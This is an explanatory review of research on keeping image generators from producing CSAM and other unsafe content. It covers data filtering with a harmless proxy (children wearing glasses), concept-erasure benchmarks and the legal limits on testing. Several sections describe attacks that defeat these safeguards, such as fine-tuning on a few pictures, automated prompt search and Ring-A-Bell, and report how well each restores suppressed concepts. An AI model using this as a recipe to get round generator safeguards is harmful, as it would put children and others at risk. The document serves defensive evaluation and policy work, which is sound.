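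The results for the automated search aren't directly comparable with those for simple prompts, because each search generated up to 200 pictures and the raters saw one that software had already labelled as a child wearing glasses. The counts of seven or nine queries exclude the pictures generated during the search. These counts imply that only 28% to 39% of ratings agreed with the software's label, so an evaluation that relied on software alone would have greatly overstated the attack's success.

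### Fine-tuning and personalisation

The researchers also fine-tuned the filtered models on pictures of children, which took 16 minutes on one GPU. They didn't select pictures with glasses, because the model could already draw glasses. An attacker can therefore restore a forbidden combination by teaching the model only the concept it lacks.

Fine-tuning recovered nearly all of the loss when measured in queries, but about 62% on CC3M and 80% on LAION-Face when measured by the raters' confidence. The measures differ because the number of queries hardly changes when success rates are high. Any success rate from 78% to 94% corresponds to two queries.

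The researchers compared fine-tuned filtered models with unfiltered models that had no extra training, so the comparison lacks one of the controls described earlier. If the same fine-tuning would also improve the unfiltered models, the filter's remaining effect is larger than the results suggest.

To test personalisation, the researchers gave both models in each pair the same training. The subjects were three child actors who became famous after the datasets were collected, so neither model could draw them from their names. Five internal raters judged the pictures because the researchers considered it unethical to send pictures of identifiable children to outside raters. The researchers found no significant difference between the filtered and unfiltered models in how often the pictures showed a child wearing glasses or looked like the particular child.

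With only 30 pictures per model, the experiment could have missed a small difference. On CC3M, the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 0.8 points of confidence to a gain of about 0.1, which rules out anything close to the 2.38-point loss that the filter caused for an attacker using simple prompts. The result is also plausible because the attacker's photographs supply the child's appearance, which the filter was meant to keep out of the model.

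### Pictures of older children

When the filtered models did draw a child wearing glasses, the child usually looked older. The table gives the mean age that raters reported, counting only ratings the researchers classed as successes.

| Model and prompts | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, simple prompts | 7.6 years | 7.4 years |
| Filtered, simple prompts | 15.0 years | 15.4 years |
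| Filtered, automated search | 14.6 years | 13.9 years |
| Filtered and fine-tuned, simple prompts | 11.3 years | 9.9 years |

These averages understate the filter's effect on age because they exclude every picture in which the rater saw an adult. In one example from an earlier version of the study, Creţu and colleagues gave three models the same prompt and seed. Raters put the youngest person's age at 0 to 1 in the unfiltered model's picture, 25 to 35 in the filtered model's and 1 to 5 after fine-tuning. In an example where the unfiltered model drew a teenager, the filter made little difference.

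The shift in age makes "12 queries" harder to interpret. A picture that seems to show a 17-year-old counts as a success, just like one that seems to show a small child. If success required a younger child, the filtered model would need more than 12 queries, but the study doesn't report how many. A success rate can therefore show that a concept has returned without showing that the pictures have changed.

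Fine-tuning narrowed the age gap but did not close it. With style and image quality controlled for, the remaining gap was an estimated 2.6 years for CC3M and 3.3 for LAION-Face, though the paper's introduction describes it as only two years. When prompts named no style, the fine-tuned CC3M model also had about five times the unfiltered model's odds of producing an image that looked like a drawing or a doll. The LAION-Face model showed no significant change in style.

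### A test of perfect filtering

The training data for all these filtered models still included thousands of children that the detector missed, so a better detector might have protected the models. To find out what a perfect detector could achieve, Creţu and colleagues chose a concept that could not have been in an existing model's training data. This was Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon released in November 2022, after Stable Diffusion 1.4 had finished training. For this character, Stable Diffusion 1.4 is equivalent to a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

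The researchers prompted the model with Sprigatito's name and with 20 written descriptions of the character, generating five pictures from each description. None of the pictures showed Sprigatito. A hundred failures rule out only success rates above about 3%, but the character didn't exist when the model was trained, so there is no reason to expect prompts to produce it.

Fine-tuning on 200 pictures succeeded. After the researchers retrained both the U-Net and the text encoder, one researcher judged that 87 of 100 generated pictures showed Sprigatito wearing glasses.

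The name might have helped, because "gatito" is Spanish for "little cat", so the researchers repeated the experiment with its letters shuffled. When they retrained only the U-Net, the model learned the character and could place it in a forest, but it couldn't reliably add glasses. Retraining the text encoder as well raised the success rate to 85 out of 100. Learning to combine a new subject with something familiar can thus require changing more of the model than learning the subject alone.

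Creţu and colleagues conclude that even perfect filtering doesn't withstand fine-tuning. Whether this counts as a failure of filtering depends on the filter's purpose. If the aim was to keep knowledge of the character Sprigatito out of the model, the filter succeeded, since the model had no such knowledge to recover and had to learn the character during fine-tuning. Any capable generator can learn a new character, which is why people use fine-tuning.

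By the standard that Creţu and colleagues set, the filter fails to protect a model whose weights are public, because fine-tuning takes far less work than training from scratch. Better detection cannot fix this, because the attacker supplies the missing pictures after the filtering.

The experiment can't show whether perfect filtering would at least slow an attacker down. It has no comparison model that could already generate Sprigatito, and it measures success only after training, not how quickly the model learned. So the result doesn't contradict *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, which treats filtered training as the gold standard for resisting relearning. A filtered model may still take longer to learn a concept than an erased model takes to recover it.

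Sprigatito may also be unusually easy to learn. It has one fixed design, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 had already been trained on images of cats and cartoons. "Child" covers people of many ages and appearances, so a model trained without pictures of children might need more pictures and more training to learn the concept. On the other hand, it would already have learned what adults look like. A more direct test would be to train a model on data that people had carefully checked for children, then fine-tune it alongside one trained on unfiltered data, but the checking would be expensive.

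### Effects on mothers and playgrounds

Filtering out pictures of children also removes whatever else those pictures show. To measure how much this degraded the models, the researchers prompted each one 50 times for each of three related concepts: a woman, a mother and a playground.

The clearest loss was in pictures of playgrounds. For the LAION-Face model, raters' confidence that a picture showed a playground fell by 2.28 points, about as much as their confidence that it showed the proxy concept. The CC3M model showed no significant loss. Creţu and colleagues suggest that the results differ because every LAION-Face picture contains a face, and the faces in playground pictures mostly belong to children. More than half of the CC3M pictures contain no people, so many pictures of empty playgrounds probably remained after filtering.

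After filtering, mothers in the generated images became older, by 12.5 years on CC3M and 8.8 years on LAION-Face. Koltermann reports that unfiltered models often generated mothers with babies, and that the babies disappeared after filtering. The filtering was intended to remove the babies, but not to change the women's age. On LAION-Face, pictures of women and mothers also became more likely to look like paintings or dolls.

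Pictures removed by mistake might explain some of these effects, so the researchers trained another pair of models with filters that made fewer such mistakes. On LAION-Face, mothers were no longer significantly older and women no longer looked more stylised. On CC3M, the more precise filter caused a significant loss of playgrounds, which the cruder one had not. The researchers conclude that both filters have side effects. But they trained only one model with each filter on each dataset, so some of these differences may be chance variation between training runs.

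Most of this would not have shown up in CMMD, a general measure of image quality that compares generated pictures with real ones as a group. CMMD changed significantly in only two of eight comparisons, both on CC3M. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) argues that filtering often means discarding vast amounts of data, which lowers general image quality, and that it frequently leaves some of the target content behind while adding new biases. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) states that unsafe concepts often persist after filtering and that retraining is expensive. The experiments support the claims that filtering leaves some target content behind and adds bias, but they show little loss of general quality even when more than a quarter of the pictures were removed.

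Other kinds of filtering can do more general damage. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) compares models trained with and without an extra quality filter, whose criteria included the shape and brightness of pictures. After filtering, two of three benchmark scores fell and the third hardly changed, while the score for drawing legible text dropped from 0.52 to 0.12. The developers therefore left the filter out. The filter didn't target a particular concept, so the result is not evidence about safety, but it shows that a filter can damage an ability with no obvious connection to its criteria. A developer who filters out children would need to test many more concepts than mothers and playgrounds.

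### Small models and large ones

The models in these experiments were trained on a far smaller scale than commercial generators. Each took about five days to train on four GPUs, produced low-resolution pictures and used the architecture of Stable Diffusion 1. Creţu and colleagues argue that these limits matter little, because they measured the difference between matched models and needed only recognisable pictures of children. They expect similar results with newer architectures because filtering is applied to the training data, but nobody has yet tested this.

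They also argue that CC3M gives an upper limit on the attacker's difficulty. At the same detection rate, filtering a larger dataset would miss more pictures of children, and a model trained on it would generalise better. The results are consistent with this, but the LAION-Face model needed only slightly fewer queries (9 rather than 12), even though its dataset contained about 53 times as many missed pictures of children. The datasets differ in too many other ways to show how protection depends on the number of missed pictures. Training on several versions of one dataset, each with a different number of pictures of children left in, would show that directly.

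The experiments also don't test filtering out sexual content. Creţu and colleagues filtered out children instead because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". Some developers do filter out sexual content. Runway, which develops generative video models, says in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that it uses several screening methods to avoid training on sexual content involving minors or adults. The experiments don't show how well such screening works, or how much a developer would gain by removing both children and sexual content.

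### Whether glasses are a good proxy

Every conclusion about CSAM depends on the assumption that a filter that makes it harder to generate images of children wearing glasses would have a similar effect on CSAM. Researchers would usually test this by measuring both concepts in several models and checking whether the results rise and fall together, but they can't do so here because that would involve producing CSAM. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't confirm the assumption.

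The proxy requires a visible face, and any people in the pictures are clothed, so the test covers neither bodies nor pictures without faces. Glasses are also small and common, and adding them changes little else in a picture. They might be much easier for a model to add than a concept that affects the whole scene, in which case the low query counts would overstate the danger.

The training data also differ. Many children wear glasses, so the unfiltered models had probably seen the exact combination they were asked to draw. If a developer removes known abuse images but keeps other pictures of children, the model would have to combine concepts it had seen only separately to produce the illegal content. The unfiltered models may therefore have had an easier task than the model they represent, which would exaggerate the benefit of filtering. Removing pictures of children wearing glasses from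 the "unfiltered" dataset would have made the comparison more realistic.

The real concepts may also be linked in ways that children and glasses aren't. ATHENE, a German cybersecurity research centre, reports a study of six widely used generators in which every prompt explicitly asked for adults in erotic pictures. All six still produced some people whom the researchers' analysis classified as minors. Apparent age and sexual content therefore aren't independent in released models, and a proxy made from two unrelated concepts may miss how the real ones interact.

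These differences don't all push the result in the same direction, so readers can't correct the query counts by raising or lowering them. Researchers could reduce the uncertainty by repeating the experiment with several harmless combinations, including some that change a person's whole body or posture. If filtering affected them all similarly, the result for glasses would be less likely to be peculiar to glasses. Creţu and colleagues warn that more complex proxies may need larger training sets, because researchers can measure how much a filter suppresses a combination only if the unfiltered model can draw it.

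## Benchmarks and the judging of images

An attack success rate is calculated from verdicts on individual images. Creţu and colleagues paid people to give those verdicts, but most studies use software because there are so many images to judge. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests seven safety methods on 33 concepts with about 10,000 prompts per concept, which produces more than two million images even at one image per prompt.

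### How each judge decides

| Judge | What it looks for | When an image counts | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | Exposed body parts | A listed part scores above a threshold, such as 0.6 | Misses parts that are small, hidden or seen from behind |
| Q16 | Inappropriate content of any kind | The image is closer to "inappropriate" than to "appropriate" | Can't tell violence from other offensive content |
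| Style classifier | 129 classes of painting | The target artist is among the top three guesses | Can miss a clear imitation or accept a loose one |
| CLIP comparison | The best match among ten descriptions | The target gets at least 90% of the total score | Rejects a correct picture when two descriptions are similar |
| Celebrity detector | Faces it has learned | It recognises the target's face | Can miss a likeness if the face is distorted |
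| Vision-language model | Whatever the tester describes | The model answers yes | Depends on the wording and any example pictures |
| Human raters | Whatever the tester describes | Most raters agree, or a rating passes a set point | Disagree about borderline pictures |

Q16 uses CLIP to convert an image into a vector and picks the closer of two learned vectors, so the tester has no threshold to adjust. Tae and colleagues used Q16 to measure violence, although it would also flag a sexual image. They reduced this problem by choosing 256 prompts that were labelled violent and had low nudity scores.

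Classifiers with a fixed list of answers have a different weakness, in that a low score doesn't show whether the image generator or the classifier failed. When the original FLUX model imitated Van Gogh or Picasso, the style classifier never ranked the right artist first, so Tae and colleagues counted an image as correct if the artist was among the top three guesses. In their CLIP comparison, the ten descriptions included both "two cats" and "three cats", and none of the original Stable Diffusion model's pictures of two cats passed. The model may have drawn the wrong number of cats, or CLIP may have failed to tell the two descriptions apart. The same doubt applies to the low scores for cassette players in earlier tests.

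A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, can judge whether an image shows a concept that has no dedicated classifier. Moon and colleagues show it three of the original model's images as examples, then have it reason step by step about a new image generated from the same prompt. On two labelled test sets, it correctly judged 83.2% of images of cartoon characters and 82.5% of images in artists' styles.

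Those accuracy figures don't show whether the judge's errors were false positives (detecting a concept that isn't there) or misses. But after the erasure method Receler had removed characters and other intellectual property, the judge still detected the target in only 2.6% of images. The figure could not have been that low if the judge had wrongly detected a character in 17% of the images without one. Its errors on these images were therefore probably mostly misses, which make an erasure look more successful than it was.

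People also make mistakes, and some of their disagreements are matters of judgment. Chen and colleagues settled their three annotators' disagreements by majority vote. If each annotator were wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But voting can't settle what should count as horror or correct a misunderstanding that all three share. Chen and colleagues found that people and software differed most in how much they tolerated and in how they interpreted abstract or artistic pictures.

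Human ratings can also give reason to doubt a result that looks decisive in software. Tae and colleagues asked 20 people to rate how well two fine-tuning attacks, CSR and ReFLUX, had restored concepts. On a five-point scale, CSR averaged 4.62 and ReFLUX 4.52. Their Q16 scores were much further apart on some of the same material. For violence on the ESD-protected version of FLUX, for example, CSR scored 60.55% and ReFLUX 25.65%. The participants saw only 20 sets of pictures, too few to tell whether the gap in Q16 scores was too large. None of the pictures showed nudity, so the ratings can't be used to check NudeNet.

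### What a judge's errors do to a success rate

Let $r$ be the true share of images that show the concept, $s$ the chance that the judge recognises such an image, and $f$ the chance that it wrongly flags an image without the concept. The measured rate is then

$$m = s\,r + f\,(1-r)$$

Take the invented example from earlier, and assume a fairly good judge with $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$.

| Model | True rate | Measured rate | Attempts needed, true | Attempts needed, measured |
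|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 56.0% | 4 | 4 |
| Protected | 5% | 9.25% | 59 | 31 |
| Attacked | 45% | 43.25% | 6 | 6 |

The judge's errors matter most for the protected model. More than half of that model's flagged images are false alarms, and the errors reduce the number of attempts an attacker seems to need for a 95% chance of success by almost half. Even a model that never drew the concept would have a measured attack success rate of 5%. An automatic judge therefore can't establish the very low rates that a secure model would need unless people check the images it flags.

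The attack still regained 73% of the loss, because errors at a constant rate shift and shrink all three scores in the same way and so cancel out. A tester who knows $s$ and $f$ can also recover the true rate from $r = (m-f)/(s-f)$.

But the judge's error rates often differ between models. Suppose the attack also produces many harmless pictures of bare skin, which raises $f$ to 0.15 for the attacked model alone. That model's measured rate rises to 48.75% and the regained share to 84%, although the attack has brought back no more of the concept. To catch this, testers need to check a sample of images from every model by hand, including images the judge did not flag.

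### Which body parts count as nudity

Tae and colleagues scored the same images for nudity in two ways, both with NudeNet and a threshold of 0.6. The strict measure counts female breasts, genitals of either sex, buttocks and the anus. The permissive measure also counts male chests, bellies, armpits and feet. Any difference between the two scores therefore comes from the list of body parts.

| Model | Strict | Permissive |
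|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, original | 52.28% | 69.47% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, six protected versions | 8.60% | 18.77% |
| The same six after CSR | 40.29% | 54.91% |
| FLUX, original | 19.65% | 51.58% |
| FLUX, six protected versions | 7.60% | 23.68% |
| The same six after CSR | 50.47% | 68.01% |

The permissive measure more than doubles the average score of the unattacked Stable Diffusion models and triples that of the FLUX models. In one set of 285 images, 44 counted only under the permissive measure. NudeNet had detected armpits in 26 of them, and in 21 of those, armpits were the only reason the image counted.

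The choice of measure can also reverse a conclusion. After the attack on the ESD version of FLUX, explicit nudity appeared 1.7 times as often as in the original model, but under the permissive measure the attacked model scored slightly below the original. The change is larger still for Ring-A-Bell, the prompt attack, against the MACE version of Stable Diffusion. It succeeded on 2.11% of images (six) under the strict measure and 34.39% (98) under the permissive one, where it narrowly beat CSR.

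If the strict verdicts are correct, the permissive measure's false-positive rate on Stable Diffusion images is 36% for the original model, 11% for the protected models and 24% for the attacked models. These rates differ widely, so there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel. The regained share on Stable Diffusion happens to be similar under both measures, at 73% and 71%, but on FLUX it is 356% under the strict measure and 159% under the permissive one.

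The strict measure is clearly better for a developer who wants to prevent explicit images, although NudeNet can still miss an explicit image if the relevant parts are small or partly hidden. Older studies often used the permissive list, so a reader who compares their scores with newer strict ones may mistake a change of measure for better protection.

### Two benchmarks that disagree

A benchmark fixes the prompts, judges and scoring so that testers can compare many methods. Two of the broadest benchmarks differ in their conclusions about several well-known methods.

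| | Moon and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
| Methods | 7 | 13, including three strengths of Safe Latent Diffusion and two versions of ESD |
| Concepts | 10 celebrities, 10 styles, 10 items of intellectual property, 3 NSFW concepts | Nudity, violence and horror |
| Main prompts | About 10,000 per concept, written by a language model | 5,637 from four collections |
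| Judge for NSFW images | Q16 | A model that answers questions about pictures |
| Other tests | Ring-A-Bell, five other languages, related concepts, image quality, cost | Ring-A-Bell, amount of training data, other body parts, image quality |

Chen and colleagues chose their judge after comparing four candidates, including NudeNet, with the annotators' labels. They describe the earlier benchmark as a test of objects and styles, but its current version also covers NSFW images, so the two benchmarks overlap. The next table gives the share of NSFW images that each method removed. The figures for Moon and colleagues are calculated from their published rates, and a range covers different versions of a method.

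| Method | Ordinary prompts, Moon | Ordinary prompts, Chen | Ring-A-Bell, Moon | Ring-A-Bell, Chen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 48% | 58–92% | 36% | 32–96% |
| ESD | 47% | 5–8% | 40% | 15–24% |
| MACE | 47% | 34% | 55% | 85% |
| AC | 32% | 29% | 26% | 22% |
| UCE | 7% | 26% | 2% | 46% |

The results for AC are close, but those for ESD and UCE differ so much that a developer would draw opposite conclusions about which to use.

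Both groups also tested ESD on I2P, a public collection of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. ESD removed 44% of NSFW images according to Moon and colleagues and between 6% and 10% according to Chen and colleagues. Different prompts don't explain this gap, and a more likely cause is the choice of concepts for ESD to erase. In their main test, Chen and colleagues gave it one list of 14 terms, including "nudity", "weapons" and "distorted face". They think that such methods depend on settings chosen for each concept. When they erased nudity separately, one version of ESD removed 44% of the nudity that Ring-A-Bell produced. It did much worse on violence and horror, so the long list may only partly explain the gap.

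Differences between the judges may account for some of the remaining disagreement. Chen and colleagues describe their judge as sensitive, and it may flag mild images that Q16 does not. Running both judges on the same images would show how much of the disagreement comes from the judging.

Prompts do affect other rankings. With the same judge and models, MACE removed 19% of NSFW images on I2P but 47% on prompts that Moon and colleagues generated with a language model. I2P is also a weak test of nudity. According to Moon and colleagues, only 2.8% of its images had a NudeNet probability above 50%, so a score averaged over the whole collection mostly measures things other than nudity. Tae and colleagues therefore used only the 95 prompts with high nudity scores.

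Overall rankings depend on how the benchmark combines its tests. Moon and colleagues rank the seven methods on nine measures and average the ranks. UCE comes first with an average rank of 2.8, and Receler second with 3.3. But six of the nine measures concern image quality, side effects or efficiency. On the three that measure suppression, UCE comes sixth, fifth and sixth, while Receler comes first on all three. A developer mainly concerned with safety would do better to rank methods on suppression first, then check whether the best ones remain useful enough.

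In both benchmarks, MACE follows harmless prompts poorly after NSFW erasure. On ImageReward, which scores images using a model trained on human preferences, MACE gets −1.40 in one study and −1.88 in the other, the lowest score in each. The original model scored 0.17 in the first study.

### What FID and CLIPScore miss

FID starts by running every picture through an image classifier and recording a list of numbers from inside the network. For a set of real pictures, these lists have a mean $\mu_r$ and a covariance $\Sigma_r$, which describes how the numbers vary together. For the generated pictures, they have $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$. The score is

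$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

and lower is better. The prompts don't appear in the formula. If a generator drew a thousand good pictures and somebody shuffled them so that each had the wrong caption, FID would be exactly the same.

CLIPScore compares an image with its prompt. CLIP converts both into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, often multiplied by 100. Because a single number covers the whole prompt, an image with two vases instead of three may score only slightly lower.

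*The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compared these measures with two more detailed tests, TIFA and GenEval, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. TIFA has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions about what the pictures should show, such as the colour of an object or the number of people. A vision-language model answers the questions from the picture, and the score is the percentage it gets right. GenEval uses 553 prompts to test skills such as counting and drawing two named objects together.

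| Model | FID | CLIPScore | TIFA | GenEval, two objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.23 | 26.5 | 76.3 | 34.9 |
| RECE | 17.51 | 26.0 | 74.8 | 27.5 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 21.85 | 25.5 | 73.9 | 25.8 |
| DES | 16.23 | 25.5 | 71.6 | 30.1 |
| STEREO | 21.69 | 24.6 | 69.9 | 17.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 20.67 | 23.9 | 63.1 | 20.5 |
| MACE | 24.87 | 23.8 | 62.6 | 8.8 |

DES, which retrains the text encoder to move unsafe prompts towards a safe one, best illustrates the problem. Its FID is better than the original model's, and its CLIPScore is only one point lower. But its score on TIFA's questions about food fell from 84.1 to 71.1. CLIPScore stayed near 30 in every category, so it didn't show that food was the worst affected.

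The word "illusion" describes FID better than it describes CLIPScore. CLIPScore ranks the six protected models in the table in the same order as TIFA, apart from a tie between DES and Safe Latent Diffusion. Its weakness is that the best and worst protected models are only 2.2 points apart, so a one-point loss is more serious than it sounds. TIFA also relies on a fallible judge, and even the original model fails almost a quarter of its questions.

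FID also varies too much between studies for published figures to be comparable. For MACE after NSFW erasure, Moon and colleagues report an FID of 22.2, Yousaf and colleagues report 24.9, and Chen and colleagues report 51.2.

Yousaf and colleagues trace much of the damage to the text encoder. They measure how widely the vectors $\mathbf z^{(i)}$ of $B$ harmless prompts spread around their average $\bar{\mathbf z}$:

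$$S = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\|\mathbf z^{(i)}-\bar{\mathbf z}\|^2$$

After training with DES, the text encoder's vectors had 80% of their original spread. For food prompts the figure was 68%, and across DES's categories a smaller spread went with a larger loss on TIFA. When the vectors are closer together, the U-Net has less information to tell prompts apart. Adding a penalty for lost spread to DES raised its TIFA score from 71.6 to 74.5, which supports this explanation. The explanation can't cover every method, though, because MACE doesn't change the text encoder and still loses more than DES.

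Testing related concepts can reveal damage that all these averages hide. For each erased concept, Moon and colleagues check 100 words that CLIP places close to it. After they erased Pikachu, a yellow cartoon character, the share of banana prompts that produced a banana fell from 80% to 20% with ESD and to 10% with Receler. Few developers would anticipate this link, which is a good reason to have software choose the related concepts.

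### From Stable Diffusion 1.4 to current generators

Most of the experiments described so far use Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022, or the closely related version 1.5. Researchers keep using these models because they are small and public, and to compare new results with old ones. Current generators have different networks and text encoders, and they follow prompts much better.

The available comparisons suggest that success rates on one model version don't carry over to another. SAGE, which Yousaf and colleagues built by adding two penalties to DES, let through an average of 1.2% of unsafe images across five sets of prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4. On version 2.1, the average was 12.2%, and the rate for the Ring-A-Bell prompts was 30.8%.

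Results on FLUX differ even more for some methods. In Tae and colleagues' tests, AC removed 80% of explicit nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 but only 5% from FLUX. The second figure is imprecise because the original FLUX model produced only 56 explicit images out of 285, three more than the AC version. ESD, EAP and MACE were the strongest methods on both models before any attack, so the ranking was partly the same.

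A poor result on FLUX may also reflect how the method was adapted to it. EAP, for example, was designed to train everything in the U-Net except cross-attention. FLUX has no separate cross-attention layers, so Tae and colleagues trained its attention layers instead, and the version they tested was a somewhat different method. ESD needed no such changes, because its published code already supports FLUX. The code also supports the newer FLUX.2-Klein, so testers could easily repeat at least the ESD experiments on that model.

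Erasure may damage utility more in newer models than these tests suggest. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 counted objects correctly in only 36.9% of GenEval's counting tests. It did so badly at positioning objects and matching attributes to them that Yousaf and colleagues left those tests out. Tests on a model that never had a skill, such as placing objects correctly, can't show whether erasure would damage that skill in a current generator that has it.

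Fine-tuning brought suppressed concepts back on both Stable Diffusion and FLUX, despite their different designs, so other open-weight models probably share the weakness. But researchers would have to measure again on each model how quickly the concepts return and which erasure method lasts longest. The two benchmarks and the other two studies tested no model newer than FLUX.1-dev, which dates from 2024.

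## Testing when the images would be illegal

When the suppressed concept is CSAM, a test that produces even one image can be a crime. In the UK it is illegal to create, possess or distribute child abuse images, including AI-generated ones (UK government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, 2026). According to Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues in *Evaluation without Generation* (2026), even a failed attempt is unlawful in the United States, so a tester there could break the law while showing that a safeguard works.

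### What testers can't measure

A company or university faces serious legal risk if it measures how often an original model produces CSAM, how far a safety measure lowers that rate, or how much of it an attack restores. Testing adversarial fine-tuning would also require illegal training images. Researchers can use legal proxies, such as images of a child wearing glasses, but they can't check whether the results hold for CSAM without facing the same risk.

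The gap affects developers' daily work as well as published research. In its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the UK Home Office explained that developers can't tell when their safeguards fail or verify that a repair has worked. Thorn, a US nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, has a similar difficulty with its own models. When one performs badly, Thorn's engineers have to wait for feedback from partners who are legally allowed to store and review the material, as Mithani (2025) reports in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*.

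One lawful substitute is to test separately whether a model can draw children and whether it can draw nude adults. In Thorn's view, a model that can do both can combine them. But each test gives only a yes or no, not a success rate to compare before and after a safety measure. A model that lacks one of the abilities isn't necessarily safe either, because fine-tuning can supply it, as it did for Creţu and colleagues' filtered models.

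Some tests involving adults are also restricted. In England and Wales, creating a fake intimate image of a real person can be an offence, so testers could break the law by checking whether a model combines nudity with a named person's likeness. They could work with adults who agree to it, but they have no such option for children.

### The UK testing defence

On 12 November 2025 the UK government proposed an exemption for authorised testers. The bill then before Parliament already included a power to permit tests of image generators for CSAM. Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, explained in *Crime and Policing Bill*, a letter to another member of the House of Lords, that the proposed version would also cover extreme pornography, non-consensual intimate images and advice on grooming children.

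The version that Parliament passed is in sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. It lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised people a defence to certain offences while they test technology for either of two purposes:

- investigating whether someone may have made or adapted it to create prohibited material
- testing whether it may be possible to use it for that.

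The first purpose fits a suspicious model found online, while the second fits a developer's check on an ordinary generator before release.

The Act doesn't list who may become a tester. In the UK government's press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), ministers named AI developers and charities as possible testers, including the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds abuse images online and has them removed. The Home Office memorandum adds that the Secretary of State could authorise people in government departments.

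The regulations may attach conditions to an authorisation, or leave the Secretary of State to set them case by case. They may also allow authorisations to be suspended or withdrawn, allow fees to recover costs, and create offences, punishable by a fine, for testers who break the conditions. The Home Office wants the power to create offences in case a tester seriously fails to follow safety rules. The government also promised an expert group to help design safeguards against leaks and protect researchers' wellbeing.

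Parliament must approve the draft regulations but does not vote on individual authorisations. The Home Office defends this arrangement because testers will change over time and delays could leave gaps in testing. The arrangement also means that the most important details for a researcher, such as whether a tester may retrain a model or must destroy the images immediately, could be set in conditions that Parliament never debates.

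The defence can cover only the offences listed in section 112. For England and Wales these include:

- making, distributing or possessing indecent photographs of children, or possessing other prohibited images of them
- possessing advice about abusing children
- making, possessing or supplying a generator built for child abuse images
- publishing obscene material or possessing extreme pornography
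- sharing intimate images, or creating or requesting fake ones of adults.

Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own lists. Northern Ireland's list has no offence specifically about sharing or faking intimate images of adults, so which tests the defence covers may depend on where the tester works. The Secretary of State can amend the lists by further regulations.

### Whether anyone can use the defence yet

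The power to create the defence is now law. The bill received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to the UK government's page on the *Crime and Policing Bill 2025*, and sections 111 and 112 came into force on 29 June. These sections alone don't protect testers, who also need regulations that set out the defence and an authorisation from the Secretary of State.

The official text of the Act mentions no regulations made under section 111 and no authorised tester, but it wouldn't necessarily, because ministers publish regulations separately. The government's factsheet dates from May 2026, before the power took effect, so it can't show whether anyone has been authorised since. These documents show that testers may receive a defence, but not that any tester has one. Until a company is authorised, its legal position is as the Home Office described it in November 2025, when it said that companies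 were either blocked from such tests or faced significant legal risk.

The same Act creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a generator for child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Its definition of a generator covers programs, electronic information and services, which is broad enough to include a LoRA file. The official text still marks the offence as "prospective", meaning not yet in force.

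Once the offence is in force, a researcher who fine-tunes a protected model to see whether it can produce CSAM might commit it by adapting the model, before generating anything. That is presumably one reason section 112 includes the offence among those the testing defence can cover. Under a separate exemption in the Act, a website that hosts models doesn't commit the offence by storing a user's upload if it didn't know what the file was and removed it promptly on finding out. Automatic screening could give a host that knowledge, so hosts will have to decide how certain an alert must be before they act on it.

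### The United States

As of September 2025, US federal law did not protect companies or researchers who test models for CSAM, according to Mithani. Some states, including Arkansas, exempt adversarial testing from their possession laws, but a state exemption doesn't protect anyone from federal prosecution. Only the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a clearinghouse for reports of abuse, had federal authorisation to handle CSAM.

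Researchers at Stanford proposed a change in July 2025. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow there and one of the authors, wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour, a law under which companies could test their generators for CSAM without fear of prosecution. She also described three weaker options:

| Option | Advantage or precedent | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public letter from the Department of Justice | A 2022 policy protected good-faith security researchers from hacking charges | The department can withdraw it |
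| Executive order | Needs no vote in Congress | The next president can revoke it |
| Private agreements with individual companies | Could start with one company | Doesn't work for a whole industry |

Offenders could pose as testers, so Pfefferkorn would protect only people who work for a particular company or have a contract with it. That would keep out impostors, but it would also exclude independent academics unless a company hired them, and the company would then have a say in what they tested and published. The UK Act does not contain this restriction, so the Secretary of State could authorise a university directly. Pfefferkorn has also met political resistance from people who see a safe harbour as a favour to large technology companies.

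Meta, Microsoft and the model-sharing site CivitAI are among the companies that committed in 2024 to Thorn's child-safety principles, which include testing models for AI-generated CSAM. The law makes that commitment difficult to keep. Few companies talk publicly about their testing, possibly because they fear prosecution. Anthropic told Mithani that its experts test for child sexual exploitation material but didn't describe how. Thorn avoids some tests because its staff can't tell which ones are legally risky.

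### Auditing an add-on without making an image

Another approach looks for evidence inside the model instead of generating images. Suriyakumar and colleagues developed this method with researchers at Thorn for sites such as CivitAI and Hugging Face, where users share LoRA add-ons. CivitAI alone reports hundreds of thousands of new LoRAs trained in a month. Even if the tests were legal, nobody could prompt each one and look through the results.

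The method, Gaussian probing, answers a narrow question: did someone train this add-on directly on pictures from a harmful category? It works as follows:

1. The auditor attaches the add-on, $\Delta$, to the generator it was made for.
2. The program draws $m$ random latents, $\nu_1$ to $\nu_m$. There is no prompt.
3. It runs each latent through $T$ denoising steps and records the activations, the numbers that a chosen layer inside the network produces at each step. It never decodes a latent into a picture.
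4. It averages the activations over all steps and latents.
5. A classifier, trained on add-ons that people have already labelled, judges from this average whether the new one is harmful.

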